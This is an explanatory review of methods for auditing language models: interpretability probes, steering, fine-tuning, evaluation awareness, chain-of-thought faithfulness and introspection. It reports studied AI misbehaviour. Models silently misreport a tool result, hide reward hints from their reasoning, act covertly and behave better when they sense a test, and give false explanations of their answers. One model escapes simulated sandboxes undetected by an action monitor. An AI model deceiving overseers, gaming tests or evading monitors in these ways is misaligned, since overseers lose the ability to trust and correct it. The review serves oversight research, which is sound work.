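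Training a sparse autoencoder requires activations from a large collection of text. Connecting its features to a particular answer also requires gradients, which are used to estimate how much each feature contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to study an odd failure of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. They gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as the result and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

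The transcript alone can't show whether this was a deliberate lie about what the tool returned. The analysis suggests that the model instead worked out the sum itself and relied on its own answer. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the problem, before it had called the tool, and this feature outweighed one for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. An auditor who has to explain a failure would find this analysis much more useful than the transcript.

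Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that somebody has to interpret each sparse autoencoder feature, which can be difficult, and that the features can leave unpredictable gaps. An auditor who finds no feature for deception therefore cannot conclude that the model does not represent deception. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, discuss another tool, which reads concepts from a model's middle layers by averaging gradients over many positions in a text. Some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average. Sorting the activations into groups and discarding the groups that gave poor readings made the tool more reliable.

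### Steering

Steering changes the activations while the model is running, to see what happens to its behaviour. The auditor replaces h with

h + αv,

where v is a vector that represents a concept and α sets how strongly to add it. A negative α weakens the concept. A common way to obtain v is to average the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtract the average on similar texts that do not. In the probe example, h was (2, −1) and the probe's probability was 82%. With v = (1, 0) and α = −2, h becomes (0, −1) and the probability falls to 18%. The auditor then checks whether the model's answers change too. If they do, the concept probably influences the behaviour, which a probe alone cannot establish.

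Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to test whether a hint about rewards affected Opus 4.6. The model's instructions contained a scoring rule that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the scoring rule, it always gave an odd one. The researchers then built a vector representing the difference between "even is rewarded" and "even is penalised" and added it at a single token. Odd answers became much more common. Because any large enough disturbance may change what a model does, the researchers also tried a random vector, and odd answers were less common with it than with the reward vector.

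Steering can also produce results that an auditor would be unlikely to guess. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, steering with vectors for positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, and steering with vectors for negative emotions made it take fewer.

The method is crude, however. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to make Opus 4.6 end a rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit". They succeeded about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense. They suggest that the plan for the rhyme may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer. A steering experiment that has no effect may therefore have missed the relevant tokens or layer, and so may a failed probe.

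### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike gradient-guided search, probes, sparse autoencoders and steering. Auditors use it to find abilities that a model has but does not display. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples largely undid such safeguards. An auditor can do the same under controlled conditions and then measure what the model can do.

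A fine-tuning test gives evidence about the worst that somebody could get from the model after stealing the weights, or after downloading them if the developer has published them. It also matters if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5. An auditor can run the test with de facto white-box access.

The inference depends on how much training the auditor used. A few dozen examples can hardly teach a model advanced chemistry, so a model that answers advanced questions after such training must have known the chemistry already. With a large set of examples, the auditor may have taught the model the ability. The auditor can check this by giving the same training to another model that is known to lack the ability.

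A negative result from fine-tuning may only mean that the auditor trained the model badly. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning requires carefully chosen settings, which developers may spend weeks or months finding, and they recommend giving auditors the developer's code and settings. An auditor also learns little from fine-tuning about how the original model tends to behave, because fine-tuning changes the model being tested.

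### Evaluation awareness

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions an early example from 2024, in which Claude 3 Opus remarked during an information retrieval test that it was probably being tested. The paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the precise purpose of an alignment test. Evaluation awareness makes black-box results less reliable. It is also the case for which researchers have most thoroughly compared what models write with what their activations contain.

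Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether this recognition changes behaviour by editing the chain of thought of o3, an OpenAI model. They measured covert actions, which are roughly actions a model conceals from the people in charge of it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

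The two experiments start from very different rates of covert action, probably because researchers can remove reasoning that mentions a test only where it occurs and insert it only where it is missing. If so, removing it raised the rate almost exactly to that of the cases that never had it, while inserting it closed only about half of the gap between the two starting rates. In both experiments, o3 acted covertly less often when its reasoning mentioned a test, though it still did so fairly often. The experiments required permission to rewrite the model's reasoning, which ordinary users do not have, but not access to its activations or weights.

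Editing the chain of thought cannot help when the model does not mention the test, so researchers look for signs of unstated awareness in the activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on six open-weight models to distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use. At each model's best layer, the probes achieved an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. A score of 0.7 shows that the activations contain information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but the probe still misranks three pairs in ten. Test prompts may also differ from ordinary ones in style or format, and a probe could detect that difference even if the model has not concluded that it is being tested.

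Anthropic looked for unstated awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected organisations in April 2026. Apollo Research says that Anthropic used probes together with a tool that translates activations into text. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, gives the results for each turn of the behavioural audits:

| Signs of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
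|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the model's words only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

An auditor who could only read the model's words would have noticed that it was aware of being tested in 1.1% of turns. The activations revealed awareness in another 6.5%, about six times as many. But they clearly showed awareness in only about a quarter of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test (0.3 of the 1.1 percentage points). The internal tools may therefore miss many unstated cases as well, and the table's "unclear" category is larger than the 6.5% that Anthropic counted.

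The rate also depends heavily on whether we count turns or transcripts. remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions* reports internal signs of awareness in about 29% of transcripts. This need not conflict with the lower figure, because a transcript contains several turns and is counted if any one of them shows these signs. If 6.8% of turns showed internal signs and turns were independent, a five-turn transcript would have a 30% chance of containing at least one such turn.

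In May 2026 Anthropic published a more detailed test of an activation-to-text tool called a natural language autoencoder. Researchers trained it to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the tool found signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time in a test of whether Opus 4.6 takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, although the model never stated any such awareness. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding problems, and below 1% on real conversations whose users had agreed to the use of their data. The 16% and the 6.5% for Mythos Preview come from different models and tests and use different units, so they do not show a trend.

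Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced these figures as follows:

1. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript.
2. The tool wrote a description of the activations at each of those tokens.
3. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test.
4. They counted the transcript as aware if even one of the 50 descriptions did.

Because one description is enough to count a transcript as aware, small error rates could add up. The researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%. If the other 3% were all false alarms and occurred at random, 78% of transcripts would be counted as aware by mistake. The method counted fewer than 1% of real conversations as aware, which rules out that error rate, at least for ordinary use. In a separate sample of 50 internal Anthropic coding sessions, it flagged two, and both were about designing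 evaluations.

It is harder to establish whether the descriptions reflect what the model represents, because nobody can observe a model's belief directly. The researchers therefore changed the circumstances and checked whether the measurements changed as expected. Measured awareness was higher on tests than in real use, fell when they made the test scenarios more realistic, and responded as predicted when they steered the model's representation of being tested. This is good evidence that the tool detects something related to evaluation awareness, but the 16% figure could still be too high or too low.

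The descriptions also call for caution because the tool that writes them began as a copy of the model under study. It may recognise a familiar kind of test from the activations even if the original model had not. In some of the SWE-bench cases, the descriptions mentioned the benchmark by name. Recognising a well-known set of coding problems is also different from suspecting that a dangerous situation has been staged, and only the suspicion gives a model an obvious reason to behave better than usual.

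An auditor most needs to know how the model would behave if it did not recognise the test. Steering offers a way to find out. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic weakened the representations of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found that some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. An auditor without access to the activations would have seen only the better behaviour. More realistic tests would address the same problem without that access, but they would not show how much awareness remained. Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, also showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words.

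### Limits as audit evidence

Activation-to-text tools are the easiest of these methods to use, but their descriptions often include invented details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims occurred at a substantial rate and did not become rarer during training. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable. An auditor can catch an invented quotation by checking the text, but a false statement about the model's intentions is much harder to catch because there is nothing comparable to check it against.

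The researchers therefore use the descriptions to generate hypotheses and look for confirmation elsewhere. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another foreign language. The descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. An external auditor would have needed outside-the-box access to find this confirmation in the training data.

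False alarms are a greater problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves a hidden aim, and that a tool detects every such case but also flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 100 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 100 would be correct. A person would have to investigate each alarm by other means. Natural language autoencoders also take too much computation for use at this scale, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every set of activations they describe.

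In 2024 Casper and colleagues hoped that a thorough understanding of a model's computations would eventually provide strong evidence that whole classes of failure do not exist, which queries cannot provide. They acknowledged that researchers had achieved such an understanding only for simple tasks. Progress since then has fallen short of that hope. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says that they are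 not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lindsey nevertheless considers such tools increasingly urgent, because the alternative, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening.

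## Do models' explanations of their answers match how the answers were produced?

An auditor who cannot see a model's activations has to work from what the model writes. For a single answer, this means the chain of thought, if the developer shows it, or the explanation the model gives when asked. Either is faithful if the factors it names are the ones that produced the answer. Unfaithful explanations are hard to spot just by reading them, because a model that has learned from human writing can give a plausible reason for almost any answer.

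### Tests with planted hints

The usual test of faithfulness needs only queries and the model's reasoning text. The researcher changes one factor, checks whether the answer changes, and then checks whether the explanation mentions the factor. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
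2. Pick one of the wrong options at random and ask again, adding a hint that points to it. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed this option was correct.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, count the answer as influenced.
4. For each influenced answer, have another model judge whether the chain of thought acknowledges relying on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers influenced by a hint in which the model acknowledges that influence. Suppose the hint about the professor switches 30 answers out of 100. In 12 of these, the chain of thought includes the professor's opinion as a reason, and in the other 18 it includes only reasons based on the option's merits. The rate is 12/30, or 40%. The other 70 answers don't count because the hint didn't change them, so the model had no influence to disclose.

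Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one version, they showed models a series of solved questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions but did not mention the pattern in their explanations. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Anthropic also trained models further, rewarding answers that scored well. The models learned to exploit hints more often but disclosed this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

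Young's rates for newer models are higher. Across 10,276 influenced answers, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7%. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest, 89.9%. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The rates also depended on the hint and on who judged the reasoning:

| What the hint said | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of models |
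|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this option is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

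The keyword search counts any mention of the hint as disclosure, whereas Young told Claude Sonnet 4 to count only reasoning that depended on the hint. If a model mentions the professor's opinion, writes that it will work out the answer independently, and then argues for the professor's option, the keyword search counts this as disclosure but Claude Sonnet 4 may not. The models thus nearly always mentioned the expert but often did not acknowledge that the expert had influenced their answers. The stricter count is the relevant one for an auditor who wants to know what caused an answer.

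Some of the apparent unfaithfulness may also be noise. Young tried a sixth hint that added no text and only moved the wrong option to position (A). It switched only 186 of 5,976 answers, about 3%. Some of those switches may have been chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. If chance also produced 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row, the models would have acknowledged about 50% of the switches the hint caused, instead of 35.5%. An auditor can reduce this noise by asking the original question several times before adding the hint.

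The higher rates don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. When Young retested DeepSeek-R1, it acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the answers the hint had influenced. This is nearly twice Anthropic's figure, but the model still left out the hint about a quarter of the time. To explain the increase, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have changed.

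An auditor who can read the chain of thought will see the hint mentioned far more often than one who sees only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned it in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also found that the visible answer often omits what the model acknowledges in its reasoning. Young calls the gap suppression, which is too strong, because the prompt only told the model to select one option, and an answer that omits reasons nobody asked for does not misreport them. The hint experiments measure what models disclose unprompted, so an auditor who asks directly might learn more.

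### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests become less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores every hint gives the researcher nothing to score. They propose testing instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient and decides whether the patient has heart disease. An observer, which is another model, sees the description and the decision. It then predicts what the first model will decide about a second patient, who differs in at most two respects, such as age and blood pressure. The observer makes this prediction once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

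score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 75% of the time without explanations and 82.5% with them, the score is 7.5/25, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped observers, correcting between 11.0% and 36.5% of their mistakes. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar comparison with both human and model observers, and Mayne and colleagues describe that study's results as positive.

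An explanation might help because it is sensible, regardless of which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher across all five model families, which is evidence that they contain some information specific to the model. But the substitutes still scored between 28.0% and 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the originals, so they provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. *Strangers to Themselves* found a similar result for descriptions of general tendencies. An auditor could therefore get most of this benefit without asking the audited model to explain itself.

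Explanations can also mislead. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. One case was a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. An auditor could catch this error with one more query. Scores were lowest on such moral dilemmas, averaging 6.0%, and highest on diabetes diagnoses, at 42.8%.

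These are averages over tasks in which the models had no clear reason to misreport. Mayne and colleagues caution that an average may not be enough assurance when an auditor needs to rule out the worst case.

### Reports of decision weights

An auditor of a hiring tool may want to know which factors count and how much each one counts. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can report numbers for how much each factor counts. The paper calls these numbers attribute weights, but "decision weights" is clearer here because they are not the network's weights.

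The researchers invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random decision weight between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for size, and two flats are equal on the other three attributes. If the first flat scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.5 for size, it gets 72 − 20 = 52 points. If the second scores 0.4 and 0.1, it gets 32 − 4 = 28, so Macbeth chooses the first.

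Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training data never stated how much weight the characters gave each attribute of their options. The researchers then had the models make new choices on each character's behalf and estimated from these choices how much each attribute counted. They asked the models to report how heavily they were weighing each attribute in separate conversations, so the models could not work out the answer by looking back at their choices.

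The decision weights the models reported had a correlation with their actual weights of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect linear match and 0 no linear relationship. Common sense can't explain this, because a character such as Macbeth was as likely to be assigned a preference for low ceilings as for high ones. Without fine-tuning, the models' answers to the same questions had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the fine-tuned models' decision weights.

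Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on examples of correct reports and tested them on characters that this second round of training had left out. They also tested choices for which they had not instilled any preferences, where the models relied on whatever preferences they already had:

| Correlation between reported and actual decision weights | Before training on reports | After |
|---|---|---|
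| GPT-4o, instilled preferences | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instilled preferences | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, existing preferences | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, existing preferences | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The highest correlation found in people is about 0.80, so the trained models came close to human accuracy. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. By this measure, GPT-4o's reports about instilled preferences accounted for 29% of the variation before training and 55% after. Reports this accurate can suggest which factors matter most, but an auditor could not rely on them for any one factor.

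The result for existing preferences is closer to what an auditor needs, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. A model that prefers large flats might report that preference only because it has learned that most people prefer them. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspected at all, since training a model to make certain choices might separately have taught it to describe them. To settle that, researchers would have to change the model's activations and check whether its reports change to match, as in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

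An auditor can check such a report with queries alone, by estimating the actual decision weights from the model's choices, as the researchers did with 50 choices per character. But once the auditor has that estimate, the model's own report adds little. Asking the model to explain itself is most useful for finding out which factors to vary in the queries.

### A correct prediction from the wrong mechanism

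A model's account of how it adds two numbers can predict its answers perfectly and still be false. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, computed 36 + 59. Two processes ran in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to establish that the sum ends in 5. The model answered 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

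When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. Nothing in its activations corresponded to that procedure.

No set of sums would have exposed the error in the model's explanation, because carrying and the parallel method give the same answers. Both give 95, and both give 96 if 59 becomes 60. A wrong answer could be ambiguous too, since 85 could come from forgetting to carry the 1 or from a rough estimate that was ten too low. To tell the methods apart, the researchers had to see which features were active inside the model and how much each contributed to the answer. An auditor with that access could also suppress the features for the last digit. If the model uses the parallel method, the answer should stay near 92 but lose its correct final digit.

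Studies of other models have also found methods very different from carrying. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating these points. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a model that solves several smaller problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, it works out that the sum is even, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and ends in 4, and then combines these results.

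Models probably give the false explanation because they learn to add and to explain addition from different evidence. Training to predict the number after "36 + 59 =" rewards any internal method that works, while training to predict how somebody explains the sum rewards describing carrying, because that is what people describe. The finding concerns sums that the model does without written working. If it first writes out the carrying steps and then uses them, the same explanation may be true.

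The carrying explanation would get a perfect score on Mayne and colleagues' test, because the test compares only inputs and outputs, not the steps in between. The test can also miss an error about which inputs matter. Suppose a hiring tool's explanation is that it rejects applicants for lack of experience, when it actually rejects them for being young. Because young applicants usually have little experience, the explanation will predict most decisions correctly. But it will wrongly predict that the tool rejects a 50-year-old who has just changed careers. Mayne and colleagues take their comparison cases from real datasets, which keeps the cases plausible but also means that factors such as age and experience mostly vary together.

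An auditor with black-box access can expose the hiring tool's false explanation by testing it on invented applicants whose age and experience vary independently. The arithmetic explanation, by contrast, is wrong only about the internal process, which doesn't matter for many audits. A regulator checking whether a calculator gives correct sums need not care how it adds. The error matters more when the auditor wants to draw conclusions about untested inputs, because two mechanisms that agree on every tested input may differ on others.

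### Chain of thought as audit evidence

Researchers test whether a model relied on its chain of thought by cutting the chain short, inserting mistakes or rewording it, and then checking whether the answer changes. Young reports that when Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models, the effect varied substantially from task to task. So even if a model relied on its written reasoning for one kind of problem, an auditor cannot assume that it did for another.

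A chain of thought can be useful evidence even if it leaves things out. Korbak and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, calls reading the reasoning a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile way to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors did far better when they read the chain of thought than when they read only a model's actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning also made models easier to monitor. *Monitoring monitorability*, also from OpenAI, adds that monitoring improves if the model is asked follow-up questions and the monitor sees the new chain of thought. An auditor who asks a model about itself therefore learns more if they can also read the reasoning that precedes the reply.

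The case for relying on this evidence is strongest for problems that a model cannot solve without writing out its reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published measurements of that limit, based on tests in which models attempted mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much in its activations alone has less need to reveal its reasoning.

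AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested what models can do when instructed and gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use. For an auditor, a chain of thought that never mentions some factor has become weaker evidence that the factor played no part.

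Wang, Low and colleagues of OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied what makes models better at reasoning without a chain of thought and at controlling what their reasoning contains. Models reasoned better without a chain of thought when their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some changes to the architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, could make models better at controlling their reasoning, as could training on text written by other models. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can follow a model, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the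 technical report behind AISI's findings, write that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they expected.

Monitoring only a model's actions is a poor fallback. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

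Outside auditors often cannot read the chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offered in May 2026, reports that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic could show the full text, a summary or nothing, and for its Fable and Mythos models it showed nothing by default. If a summary does not mention a planted hint, the auditor cannot tell whether the model left it out of its reasoning or the summariser dropped it.

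## Can a model observe its own internal states?

An auditor can often check a model's explanation of an answer by changing the input the explanation cites, but this doesn't work for a report about the model's current internal state, such as "I am uncertain", because it cites no input. Such a report may also be imitation, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1, because the training data are full of people describing their thoughts and feelings. Before researchers could test whether models introspect, they had to decide what would count as introspection.

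### Definitions of introspection

Lindsey sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state:

- Accuracy: the description must be true. A model that claims knowledge it does not have fails this test.
- Grounding: the description must depend causally on the state, as Šekrst also requires. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but only because its developers trained it to say so.
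- Internality: the state must not influence the description by way of the model's own output. A model that researchers have steered to obsess about a topic may notice the obsession after a few sentences, but so would anyone else who read them.
- Metacognitive representation: the model must register the fact about its state before or while it reports it. Suppose researchers stimulate the neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" simply because that word has become the likeliest one.

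Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth. He asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because an urge to say "love" does not by itself make it answer "yes".

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a less demanding definition, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They asked Gemini, a Google model, to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do, and they conclude that it was imitating human writers.

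Comșa and Shanahan's positive example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. If "yes" scores 5 and "no" scores 3, the probability of "yes" is 88% at temperature 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote a plain fact and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about "love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". They count this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the judgement, but it fails Lindsey's internality criterion.

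*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects that this definition is too broad. A person who is shown a thermometer reading that an experimenter took while they slept can correctly say that they have a fever, but they have not introspected. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the model must learn about its state by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* compares this to the way people know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour.

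The stricter definition suits auditors better, since another model could tell them whatever can be inferred from the text alone.

### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

Song and colleagues repeated the temperature test on four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but varied the request, asking for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, even when the real setting was the opposite. In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models that saw the same request and sentence, and none did better than guessing.

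Temperature is an unusually hard case, however. The software applies it after the network has computed its scores, so temperature affects the activations only through the words it helps select. Even a model with full access to its activations would have to infer the temperature from its own text.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested models on something they do compute, the probability of a sentence. They gave 21 open-weight models pairs of sentences that differed in a single feature, which made one of them ungrammatical. The direct measure of each model's preference was the difference between the log probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. For the prompted measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English and recorded how strongly it favoured one answer.

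If models introspect, a model's prompted answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. But similar models have similar probabilities, and a model is more similar to itself than to any other, so a better match could occur without introspection. The researchers controlled for this by including very close relatives, such as versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They found that models' answers matched their own probabilities no better than similarity predicted. The models understood the questions, because they usually picked the grammatical sentence. Yet the correlation between their prompted preferences and their own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, so one explained at most about 6% of the variation in the other. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, also found no advantage beyond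 similarity.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found in *Looking Inward* that a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour could, but only after fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples to predict properties of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the reply. They then trained GPT-4o on as many examples of Llama's behaviour. On types of prompt that neither had trained on, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When they swapped the roles, GPT-4o was 49.4% accurate at predicting itself, and Llama was 36.6% accurate at predicting GPT-4o. GPT-4o's greater general ability cannot explain the result, because each model predicted itself better than the other did. A shortage of data cannot explain it either, because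 GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% as the training data increased.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although the fine-tuning included no examples of predictions about the new behaviour. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally computes what it would say and then identifies the property it was asked about. That would explain why it could not predict properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review it would write or the name of the main character in a story.

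Song, Mahowald and Hu point out that this study did not control for similarity. A near-copy of Llama might have predicted Llama just as well. This objection matters less for an auditor, who rarely has a near-copy of the model under audit. The choice of behaviours is a bigger problem, because an auditor who wants to know the second character of a reply can run the prompt, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", which is closer to what an auditor would want to know. Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%.

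Barez and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Concept injection

Comparing models shows who predicts better, but it does not show whether a particular state caused a particular report. Lindsey tested this by creating the state artificially, using steering:

1. Ask the model to tell you about a word, such as "dust", and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for other words. The difference is a vector for "dust".
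2. In a new conversation, explain that researchers may inject thoughts into the model's activations. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. Add the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at one layer while the model processes the question and replies.
4. Repeat the conversation without the vector.
5. Have another model score the replies. A reply succeeds if it is coherent, reports an injected thought and names the right concept. It must also report the thought before it mentions the concept.

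The last condition ensures that the detection is internal, because a model that has already started writing about dust could infer the injection from its own words. In one reply that failed this condition, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then noticed that something was odd.

Lindsey tested nine released Claude models and several variants, with these results at the best layer and strength for each:

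| Models | Detected and named the concept | Claimed a thought when there was none |
|---|---|---|
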